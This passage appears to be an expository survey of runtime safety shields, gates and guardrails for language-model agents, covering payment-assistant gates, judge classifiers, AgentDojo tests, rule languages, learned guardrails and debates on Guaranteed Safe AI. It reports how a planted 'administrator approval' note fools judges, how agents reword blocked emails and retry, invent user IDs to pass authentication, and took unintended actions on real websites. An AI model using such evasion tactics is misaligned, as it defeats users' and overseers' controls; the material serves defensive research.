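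Suppose the familiar route has led to 80 accidents in 1,000 trials, and a new one to none in 20. The upper ends of the Clopper-Pearson intervals give a worst-case risk of 9.9% for the familiar route and 16.8% for the new one. Both exceed 5%, so the shield falls back on permitting only actions close to the lowest risk, which keeps the agent on the familiar route. An optimistic shield compares the lower ends, 6.4% and 0%, and lets the agent try the new one. The aircraft shield used the fallback rule most of the time, because the other plane moves at random and its behaviour takes many samples to learn.

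Point estimates can cause the same problem. The researchers' estimator treats every possible outcome as if it had already happened nine times. If an untried move has three possible outcomes and one is fatal, the estimator initially gives the fatal one a probability of 33%, even if the true probability is 1%. In one antlion run, the agent with this estimator hardly left its starting area.

Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. When the shield was updated every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, unsafe episodes rose from 8.3% to 12.9% in the aircraft environment. In the gravity environment, they fell from about 4% to zero, but the average reward also fell below zero. A likely reason is that the first shield, computed without data, rates most actions as equally dangerous. Its fallback rule then permits nearly all of them, so a later first update gives the agent more time to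 explore freely.

### How far ahead the shield looks

At the crossroads, the agent chooses a road once and then follows it for 100 steps. With a horizon of 75 steps or less, the shield let it take the riskier road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 100, the agent took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe. Most of the danger must lie near the end of the riskier road, because with a constant risk per step, 32% of episodes would already be unsafe after 75 steps. More data would not have helped the shields with shorter horizons, because the danger lay beyond those horizons.

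The gravity environment showed a more gradual trade-off:

| Horizon in steps | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

A longer horizon also requires more precise estimates, because the adversary can choose the worst probability at every step. A shield with a 5% risk limit needs 72 accident-free trials to permit a move that the agent makes once. If the agent has to repeat the move 100 times, the risk per move must be below about 0.05%, which takes about 7,200 accident-free trials to show.

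## An email and payments assistant: rules on the agent's own actions

Most of the work in computing an adaptive shield goes into estimating what the environment does. Some rules make this unnecessary because they concern only what the agent itself does. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies such rules for an assistant built on a large language model. The assistant sends emails and moves money through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "transfer $400 to Bob" that other software carries out. A gate, Ray's term for the shield in this setting, permits or blocks each call before it takes effect. The assistant has to follow three policies:

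- It must not email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- It must not transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day.
- It must not send anything after the user revokes its access.

### Why two of the rules need no model

The gate enforces the transfer cap with one counter for each recipient, which resets to zero each day. If the cap is $1,000 and the agent has already sent Bob $600, the gate permits at most $400 more to him that day. For the revocation rule, the gate needs only a flag that records whether the user has revoked access.

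The safety game for these two rules is trivial. A blocked call has no outside effect, so blocking a call never adds a violation to the record. The agent therefore has a safe action in every state whose record contains no violation. The first round of the backward computation adds no dangerous states, so the winning region is every state without a violation so far.

The gate only needs to check whether the next call would break a rule, because payments have no momentum that could carry the agent past a limit, as the car's could near the edge. The check works whatever the environment does. Even if an attacker takes over the language model with a malicious email, the gate still blocks any transfer that exceeds the cap.

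The gate does rely on some outside information. It needs a trusted clock, because an assistant that supplied the date itself could label today's transfer as tomorrow's. It must also be notified when the revocation happens.

### What the record of calls leaves out

The drawback of this simplicity is that the proof covers only the record of calls, not their consequences. Suppose the assistant schedules an email for tomorrow morning and the user revokes access tonight. If the gate treats scheduling as sending, the record contains no violation, but the email still goes out after the revocation. If the bank's server executes a $600 transfer twice, Bob receives $1,200 but the counter records only $600.

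As with the water tank, the guarantee also excludes any harm the rules don't mention, so a fraudster with ten accounts can receive $10,000 a day. Blocking can itself do harm, for example by stopping a rent payment. Ray's model deliberately treats a block as having no outside consequences, so "blocking is always safe" means only that blocking never breaks the stated rules.

### Which policies a gate can enforce exactly

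Ray's first theorem identifies the policies for which a gate can prevent every violation, whatever the agent proposes, and leave every sequence of calls that obeys the policy unchanged. The second condition resembles the minimal interference that Alshiekh and colleagues proved for their shield.

A gate can meet both conditions if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's program can recognize every finite record that does not yet violate the policy. The program may store names and amounts, keep counters, and look up a fixed set of yes-or-no facts, provided the lookups are reliable.

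One direction of the proof is simple, because a gate that can recognize violations blocks any call that would cause one. For the other direction, suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then some infinite sequence of calls violates it, although every finite opening of that sequence could still continue in a way that obeys the policy. The gate therefore has to permit each call in turn, and so it permits the whole violating sequence.

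"Every payment is eventually confirmed" is such a policy. If the gate permits a payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate cannot take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed it a minute later. Ray contrasts the gate, which has to decide immediately, with edit automata, an older kind of enforcement program that can hold a payment back and release it once the confirmation arrives.

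A one-hour deadline for the confirmation would turn this into a safety property, but the shield still couldn't enforce it just by blocking actions. The hour passes whether or not the agent acts, so after a payment, doing nothing leads to a violation. The game would no longer be trivial, and the shield would need to be able to send the confirmation itself. It is easier to require confirmation before payment, which a gate can enforce by blocking.

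Ray also asks whether a program can check a set of rules for mistakes before anyone uses them. A basic check is whether the rules can ever block anything. If the rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether each is zero, no program can answer this question for every set of rules, because such rules can simulate any computer program. A program can always answer it if counters only go up and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers. The daily cap fits this restriction because each day gets a new counter, so no counter has to be reset. The checking program needs to follow only one recipient, since the same rule applies to all of them, and it can treat all totals above the cap as equivalent.

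### When a classifier judges the email

The rule about personal data is different because no simple test can decide whether an email contains any. Ray assumes that a judge, usually another language model, gives each email a risk score, and the gate blocks emails that score above a threshold. The scores can be wrong, so the gate can miss a violation or block a harmless email. Raising the threshold makes it miss more violations but block fewer harmless emails.

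For any chosen miss rate, the information available to a rule sets the lowest rate of false blocks it can achieve. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma. A designer who wants fewer errors of both kinds needs better information, such as from a better judge.

The risk of a miss grows with the number of violations, just as the drone's small risks add up. If the judge has an independent 5% chance of missing each violation, the chance that it misses at least one of 20 violations is 64%.

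Ray shows how to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee, using a method called conformal risk control. The designer collects *n* examples of violations and has the judge score them. If an episode has up to *H* steps and the acceptable risk for the whole episode is δ, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest of these scores, where

```
k = (n + 1) · δ / H, rounded down
```

With 99 examples, one step and a 5% limit, *k* is 5, so the gate blocks every email that scores at least as high as the example with the fifth-lowest score. With 20 steps instead of one, *k* is 0, and the gate must block every email. The designer would need 399 examples before the gate could permit any. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of examples, and it holds only if violations in use resemble the examples.

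An attacker can break that last condition. In one test, Ray added a note of 16 tokens (word fragments) to the judges' input. The note claimed an administrator's approval, and it raised the miss rate of 8 out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points at a fixed threshold. Gemma 2 9B, for example, went from missing 23% of violations to missing 80%. The results for the other three judges, including two Claude models, were inconclusive. Such a note has no effect on the transfer cap, because the counter doesn't use the email as input.

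Even without an attack, the judges Ray tested were not very accurate. They scored 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an assistant reads. Across 23 judges, the probability that a judge scored a random attack higher than a random request ranged from 66% to 86%. With a threshold chosen for a miss rate of at most 10%, Gemma missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of ordinary requests. The judges saw each instruction without the surrounding conversation, which makes the task harder than it would be in use.

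Context matters because the same call can be legitimate or not, depending on who asked for it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical calls, where the instruction came from the user for one call and from untrusted tool output for the other. A judge with 7 billion parameters scored the unauthorized call higher in 97% of pairs, counting ties as half. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in 56%, barely better than guessing.

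### How blocking changes what the agent proposes

Ray proves that calculating how safe an agent will be with a gate from the judge's error rates on recordings of the agent without one can fail, however much data the designer collects.

Suppose two assistants each try to email a customer list to a stranger. When a gate blocks the email, the first assistant gives up, while the second rewords it and tries again. If the judge has a 10% chance of missing each such email, independently of the others, the list gets out in 10% of cases with the first assistant and in 65% with the second if it makes up to ten attempts. The designer can't tell the two assistants apart from recordings made without the gate, because without it both succeed at the first attempt and their recordings are identical.

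A designer who knows how the agent responds to blocks can compute the best gate, which may need memory. In one of Ray's examples, the judge gives the first proposal a high or a low score. If the gate blocks that proposal, the agent makes a second one, which gets the same score whatever the first score was. The second proposal is a violation with a probability of 60% if the first score was high and 2% if it was low. To keep the total risk at 5%, a gate that stores the first score blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per episode. A gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and one with a fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

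The main experiment ran an agent in AgentDojo with two different gates and with none. The agent was Qwen2.5 7B, a small model far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Each row covers 949 episodes:

| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, high threshold | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters, lower threshold | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

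The stricter gate stopped most attacks, but only by blocking most calls. In the benchmark's office-work simulation, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the stricter gate reduced task completion from 26% to 16%. The lighter gate had no statistically significant overall effect on attacks.

Ray then repeated 389 of the episodes to compare them one by one. The strict gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate. For the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the new attacks as proof that blocking an action changes what the agent does next. Some of them may be due to chance, because even without a gate, the same 389 episodes had 45 successful attacks in the first run and 38 in the second, although the settings were meant to make the runs repeatable. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on this experiment.

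### How many real rules a program can check

Exact gates are useful only if enough real rules resemble the transfer cap. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) looked for such rules in 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of tool-using agents. It found that 85% stated no requirement that anyone could verify, since 61% gave the agent no policy and 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without saying what that means.

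The expected behaviour could even be inconsistent. In one task of a customer management benchmark, the agent had to refuse to say whether a sales lead was qualified, but in another it had to answer almost the same question.

Hong and colleagues examined three benchmarks more closely. Two had concrete rules, one for an airline's customer service and one for a voice assistant in a car. The third covered medical records, and language models wrote its policy. Ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements in scope, or 74%. The share was 86% for the two policies written by people and 60% for the medical one, so the overall figure depends on the choice of benchmarks.

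Most of the enforceable rules need only a simple check before a call, such as whether the ticket belongs to the user who wants to cancel it. Only five need more, such as tracking the order of calls or the flow of information. The rules that code could not enforce involve things like tone, invented facts and common sense. Under one such rule, the agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it. A program can't reliably recognize an explicit request, but the designers could use a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the customer types the word "compensation".

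Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without these checks. Both groups had the full policy in their instructions:

| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

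With the checks, violations of the enforceable rules necessarily fell to zero, because the same checks define a violation and block the call. More surprisingly, the agents completed at least as many tasks as they did without the checks. The two airline improvements could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error message after a block explains what went wrong, so the agent can try something else instead of finishing with a wrong result. This kind of feedback complicates Ray's error rates, but it seems to help the agents here.

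Better models make fewer such mistakes but still make them. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tests whether agents complete all required checks before taking an important action. The best of ten combinations of model and software, Claude-5 running in Claude Code, handled 67.2% of cases correctly. An error in any part of a case counts as a failure, so not every failure involved an unsafe action.

Unlike a transfer cap, many of the airline rules depend on facts beyond the agent's own actions. To decide whether a customer may still cancel, a gate must check whether the flight has already left. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates that look up such facts in the airline's database before each change. These gates need accurate records but no model of how the environment will change. If the database wrongly lists a flight as not yet departed, the gate permits the cancellation.

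The facts a rule checks should also come from a source the agent can't influence. In Hong and colleagues' version of the ticket check, the agent supplies the user ID that the program compares with the ticket, so an agent that has read the ticket could copy the owner's ID from it. A login system should supply the ID instead, just as a trusted clock has to supply the date for the transfer cap.

### Who writes the rules and who checks them

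*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and what to do if they hold. For example, a rule can check before every transfer whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, ask the user for approval. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or have a language model reconsider the plan.

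The program that matches events to rules is not learned and runs in milliseconds, but the rules' conditions and responses can include learned parts. One suggested condition is whether a message contains sensitive information, which is as hard to judge here as in Ray's example. If the response is to have a language model reconsider, the result depends on the model.

In tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions and every hazardous action by simulated household robots. In every driving scenario, it kept simulated self-driving cars from breaking traffic laws. A driving rule can check whether an obstacle is within a given distance, but the rule's author still has to work out the stopping distance, as with any other shield.

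Language models can also write the rules. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for the household robots. Of the actions these rules flagged, 96% were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of all hazardous actions. In driving, the generated rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. The rules work the same way every time, so they never catch a hazard the model left out.

A generated rule can also be too strict. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a program that translates written policies into gates. One early rule for a telephone company's agent would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests that agents made in successful runs. The developers added a test that replays recorded runs and flags such rules before anyone uses them. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports better results for 16 rules that a model wrote for the airline benchmark. They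 would have blocked none of the 49 changes in the benchmark's own correct solutions and gave the right answer in 32 of 33 handwritten tests.

*ShieldAgent* (2025) relies much more heavily on language models. It turns policy documents into rules over yes-or-no statements and groups them into "rule circuits" for different kinds of action. When an agent proposes an action, a language model plans a series of checks to decide which statements are true, and the circuit combines the answers. The rules are explicit, but the checks can be wrong about which statements are true. Hong and colleagues therefore class ShieldAgent with the learned guardrails, and Ray's analysis of fallible judges applies to it. ShieldAgent did 11.3% better than earlier guardrails on average, and 7.4% better on benchmarks its developers had not built. It was weaker where a check required facts from outside the policy documents.

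### Blocking unsafe actions and finishing the task

A gate that blocks every violation can still leave the user's task unfinished. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call this gap between blocking violations and completing tasks the most consequential finding about enforcement. In the study they cite, a safety check intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation. They rate the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from one study in a narrow domain.

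*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), the original study, gives further reasons for caution. It tested two small open models on airline and retail tasks. The safety check was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions, rather than a fixed program. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the last one anyway, so some of the remaining violations were actions the check had rejected. The 94% figure is also ambiguous, since the abstract applies it to actions and the introduction applies it to episodes.

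Many violations in the study came from agents that invented a user ID to get past the authentication step. A check can stop this only if it compares the ID with a trusted source. After a block, the agents went on to complete the task in at most 21% of episodes, and almost never in the harder retail tasks.

Hong and colleagues' agents did much better with their checks, but the agents used stronger models, and the checks were exact and explained each refusal. Neither study varied these factors separately, so it is unclear which made the difference. Dantas and colleagues also describe Agent-C, which makes the model generate a permitted call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, Agent-C raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and the share of completed tasks from 66.1% to 70.6%.

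These results come from settings with a short list of tools and written rules. An agent that operates a whole computer is harder to check. *OSGuard* (2026) tested such an agent on tasks it could normally complete, with a hidden risk added. A guardrail reduced the share of tasks that ended unsafely only from 37.8% to 33.3%, and the share completed safely stayed at 62.2%. The agent did worst when a task could destroy files. A command to overwrite a file looks the same whether the file is scrap or the only copy of someone's thesis, so a rule about the command alone has to block both or neither. A shield has to predict what the command will do to tell the two cases apart.

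## Predicting the effects of a general-purpose agent's actions

To predict what a command will do, a shield needs a model of everything the command can affect. The water tank model had 100 levels and a few possible changes per second. Nobody has such a model for an agent that can use any website and run any program.

Suppose a sports club asks an agent to move its website to a cheaper hosting company. The agent has a browser and a shell, a program that runs typed commands. It has to open an account with the new company, copy the files, point the club's web address to the new server and cancel the old contract. A safety game for this task needs a set of states, a list of the possible results of each action in each state, and a label for every state that counts as harmful.

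### What the game lacks

The set of states is too large to write down. A thousand files, each either present or deleted, give about 10³⁰¹ combinations. Leaving out irrelevant details kept the drone and Pac-Man models small, but for a general-purpose agent nobody knows in advance what is irrelevant. One of the files may be the only copy of the membership list. The agent also can't see the whole state, such as whether the club's email depends on the old contract.

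The environment's responses are just as hard to list. An engineer can look up what a shell command does, but clicking "cancel" runs another company's software, which may delete the files at once, keep them for 30 days or ask for confirmation by email. If the model allows every possible effect of a click, the opponent can respond to the first click with a disaster, so the winning region is empty and no shield exists. If the model includes only the responses the engineer thought of, a shield may exist, but its proof doesn't cover the others.

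Labelling the harmful states requires knowing what the club wants. Deleting the old files is part of the job, but it would be a disaster if the copy were incomplete. Two hours without email may not matter in July but may be serious on the day registration closes.

An engineer could still build a shield for part of the task. It could record which files have a verified copy elsewhere and block the deletion of any other file. The model this requires is small and probably accurate, but the shield covers only a danger the engineer has already identified, and it would not stop the agent from breaking the club's email.

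Agents' actions sometimes have effects outside the expected setting. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. It also reported that it has suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations, which limits the environment instead of modelling it.

### A guardrail trained on consequences

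Instead of writing an environment model, developers can train a neural network to recognize dangerous situations. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) do this for agents built on language models in *From Refusal to Recovery*. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model (1 billion parameters) that reads the same text as the agent and replaces actions it predicts will lead to harm.

The method adapts Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computed the quadrotor's guaranteed clearance. Instead of a grid of heights and speeds, ReGuard uses its latent state, the numbers with which the network represents the recent text and actions. For each latent state z and action a, it learns a value Q:

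```
Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) · l(s′) + γ · min { l(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }
```

Here s′ is the true next state, which is available to the simulator but not to the guardrail. The margin l(s′) is the distance from failure in that state, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. The second term is the smaller of this margin and the best value achievable afterwards. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 let standard reinforcement learning algorithms solve the equation. With γ close to 1, Q approximates the smallest margin that will occur if the guardrail takes over after this action. ReGuard lets the action through if Q is above 0 and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest Q.

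The quadrotor's clearance assumed the worst disturbance within a bound, whereas ReGuard's underlying equation averages over what may happen next. Suppose an action leads to a state valued at 2 metres with 90% probability, and to an unavoidable collision valued at −1 metre with 10% probability. The average is 1.7 metres, so the action counts as safe. A safety game would use the worst outcome and value the action at −1 metre. Even a perfectly trained ReGuard would therefore not guarantee safety against a worst-case environment.

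### Driving and shopping tests

In the first test, a language model steers a simulated car past obstacles using only a text description of the scene. The table shows what happened when each guardrail drove the car by itself:

| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the car's exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
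| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Training on real outcomes helped. ReGuard performed almost as well as the guardrail that knew the exact position, while much larger models without such training did worse.

ReGuard was worse at recognizing when it could no longer recover. It approved 99% of the actions after which its recovery succeeded, but flagged only 56% of those after which recovery failed. A shield derived from a correct game would block every action that leads out of the winning region, but ReGuard let many through.

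Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a version of LlamaGuard, a common type of guardrail, that they trained to detect actions leading to an immediate collision. It stopped the simulation whenever it detected such an action. This gave it the lowest failure rate, but real cars can't stop instantly. Combining it with a good recovery policy hardly helped, because it often flagged the danger too late to recover. The one-step check for the car near an edge had the same weakness.

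The shopping test is small enough to check by hand. In one run, the cart held seven items worth $469.89, the budget was $50, and the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. An unshielded Llama model with 8 billion parameters first removed items costing $68.50 and $23.95, and could still have met the budget. It then removed a $14.47 item, which took it out of the winning region. Even if it had used its last two removals on the most expensive items, the total would have been $50.99, 99 cents over budget. It eventually checked out at $118.98.

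ReGuard stayed within the budget in seven of eight such tests, and the Llama models in four or five. GPT-4o also succeeded in seven, without extra training. With so few tests, ReGuard's advantage over the Llama models is uncertain. A conventional program could also solve this game exactly if someone first wrote down the prices and the number of removals. ReGuard's contribution is learning to act on the text of a web page without a hand-written model of the game.

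In a third test, ReGuard could only advise a driver simulated by another language model. Its advice cut the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%, or from 67.8% to 57.1% when the simulated driver followed only advice that sounded urgent. These tests measured persuasion rather than prediction, because ReGuard received the correct manoeuvre in its input. Advice also cannot guarantee safety, because the driver is free to ignore it.

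ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably detects when harm occurs, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many areas have none. To use ReGuard for the club's website, somebody would have to simulate the hosting companies, the email system and the effects of losing a file. Learning the safe set avoids having to solve the game, but the simulator must still contain the game's states, replies and labels.

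### Predicting violations from past runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns from recorded runs to estimate how likely an agent is to break a rule later. The program intervenes when the risk gets too high.

An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no questions that matter for safety. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. The questions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is one state. The program then counts how often the agent moves from one state to another and turns the counts into a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state is fixed and depends only on the current state.

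To avoid treating every unseen transition as impossible, the program adds 1 to the count of each transition that the expert considers possible:

```
P(i → j) = (count(i → j) + 1) / (visits to i + number of possible successors of i)
```

If a state has three possible successors and the agent never moved to one of them in 30 visits, that transition gets a probability of 1/33, or 3%. A transition the expert rules out keeps a probability of zero.

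While the agent runs, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from its current one. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions and lets it reconsider.

A shield determines whether the agent still has a safe option, while ProbGuard predicts what the agent will probably do. If the agent usually turns off the stove before leaving, ProbGuard rates a hot stove as low-risk. If the developers replace the language model, the recorded habits may no longer apply. ProbGuard's warnings can also change the agent's behaviour, and Ray showed that recordings of an agent without a gate may not predict what it does with one.

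Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on household tasks with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024:

| Response to a predicted violation | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn and reconsider | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

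The strictest setting prevented most violations, but the agent finished less than a fifth as many tasks as before. Warnings were a better compromise, though about one run in seven was still unsafe.

ProbGuard also monitored Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a traffic violation or a collision. With a threshold of 30%, it gave no false alarms on recorded safe runs and warned of every violation, up to 15.8 seconds ahead. But one of these warnings came only 0.01 seconds ahead, which is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds a single check takes, and one of the two collision warnings came only 0.34 seconds ahead. With a threshold of 70%, the longest warning time rose to 38.7 seconds, but ProbGuard raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

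### What the learned chain guarantees

ProbGuard's theorem guarantees that, with enough recorded runs, the calculated probability of staying safe is within a chosen distance of the true probability, at a chosen confidence level. For an error of at most 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 per task because they wanted to test whether the warnings were useful with little data, so the theorem does not cover the results in the table.

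Driving is harder because the car stays in the same state in more than 99.9% of control cycles, so the risk depends on very rare transitions. The version of the theorem that works with the added counts would need an impractical number of runs. Without them, 185 to 1,016 runs are enough for the single property that ProbGuard checks. However, transitions that never occurred in those runs then have a probability of zero, which can hide a real danger, as with the shields computed from estimated probabilities.

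More data would not correct a poor choice of questions either. "Stove on, robot outside the kitchen" is one state whether the robot is fetching salt or has started a long task at the front door. If what the robot is doing affects when it comes back, the chain averages over two situations with different risks. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover such errors.

For the club's website, an expert could have ProbGuard track whether a complete copy exists, whether the address points to the new server and whether the old contract is still running. ProbGuard could then learn how often the agent cancels too early. But an expert who knows of this danger can simply block the cancellation until the copy is complete. If nobody has thought of a danger, such as the loss of the club's email, ProbGuard has no unsafe state to predict.

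### A proposal to build the missing model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build explicit models of the world for AI systems. Their framework has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check.

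A shield computed from a safety game already has this structure. The environment model is the world model, the specification defines the unsafe states, and the backward computation serves as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues aim to extend this structure to medical advice, household robots and even the climate.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. The lowest level has no model, and the next uses a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Higher levels use causal models that experts have audited, and then models proved to be consistent with the laws of physics. The top level consists of guarantees that hold in every possible world and therefore need no model. A transfer cap on a payments assistant comes close to the top level, because it limits the agent's own calls whatever the environment does.

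They also argue that modeling the world may be easier than understanding the agent. The rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well may be impossible to interpret. A shield takes advantage of this difference, since its safety proof doesn't refer to the neural network.

Defining harm is a separate problem. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, an engineer would need a model of what each user will do with the advice. To prove instead that it never gives advice it believes to be harmful, the engineer would need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. A simpler measure of harm may work in normal situations but fail when a capable system searches for actions that satisfy it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect specifications to be easiest to write for narrow tasks.

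### Conservative models and explicit uncertainty

The best argument for the proposal is that a model can be correct without being precise. The water tank's model predicts only that the inflow never exceeds 2 litres per second. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), a reply by one of the framework's co-authors, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Ammann calls such a model a "sound overapproximation", meaning that it includes everything that can really happen, and possibly more.

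Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, by listing what they might do without predicting what they will do. For the website, the model could allow any club member to edit any page at any moment. The shield would then have to lock the old files and compare them with the copy before letting the agent delete them. This requires no model of human psychology, and the agent can still finish that part of the task.

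A model can also include its own chance of being wrong. If this chance is at most ε per step, a policy proved safe in the model stays safe in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Reaching 99% over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.001%. Somebody still has to justify the value of ε, and an estimate from past data may be too low if the agent creates new situations or looks for gaps in the model.

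In one reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a strong argument for writing models down, but it doesn't show that anyone can write an adequate one.

Their second reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated harmful plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a safety proof has to rule out every route to harm, and the system needs to find only one. The system's knowledge may also be spread across a neural network that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against interpretability.

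### The critics and the replies

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not physical systems. Engineers used a verification tool to check that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 would run without certain internal errors. The tool did not check that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributed about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

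Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA. Proving that a new sequence is harmless could require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about it, and scientists at Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping a millionth of a human brain. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds estimates that the necessary biology is about a thousand years beyond current knowledge.

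Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, replied in the comments on Ammann's post that nobody had proposed such a simulation. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and a verified gatekeeper would stop the machine from making anything else. This is much more practical. However, Dickson's objection does apply to an AI system that Dalrymple and colleagues also describe, which would use a model of how molecules cause disease to verify whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a limit.

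The permitted list avoids the modelling problem because the gatekeeper only checks whether the sequence the machine is about to make is on the list, as the email gate checks a recipient against an approved list. The gatekeeper doesn't have to predict the sequence's effects, but the board still has to judge which sequences are harmless, and a useful new sequence has to wait for its approval.

Dickson also objects that a proof about a machine doesn't show that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. The physical machine may have a defective part or a hidden backdoor, and users of an internet service can't inspect it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that detects tampering, but users would have to inspect and trust that hardware too.

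Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, accepts that overapproximations can be correct but doubts that they can be useful. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that such models are feasible without being so broad that they prove nothing of interest. Another commenter asks how anyone would write such a model of human psychology to stop an AI system from manipulating its users.

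The website example supports both sides. A model that allows club members to make arbitrary edits gives a useful shield, but one that allows a click to have arbitrary effects does not, because the agent can lock the club's files but can't control the hosting company's software. A conservative model works when the agent has an action that keeps it safe under every behavior the model allows. If a message might persuade a user of anything, the only such action may be to send no message.

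Hatfield-Dodds also makes a weaker objection, that monitoring for anomalies would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The guarantee holds only if the model is correct, and a monitor like Fulton and Platzer's checks that condition. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose combining a guarantee with a monitor, with a backup system that takes over when observations contradict the model. A self-driving car, for instance, needs a backup that can bring it to a safe stop, because it can't just switch off its controller.

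*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable world models as a research priority and notes that they remain hard to construct.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is running from 2024 to 2027. ARIA planned to combine scientific world models with proofs in a "gatekeeper" that would reduce the risks from other AI agents, but the programme has since moved away from that goal.

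In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, writes that the agency cancelled a planned machine-learning project because general AI models were improving so quickly that they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. The agency redirected the project's £18 million to software tools for writing models and checking proofs.

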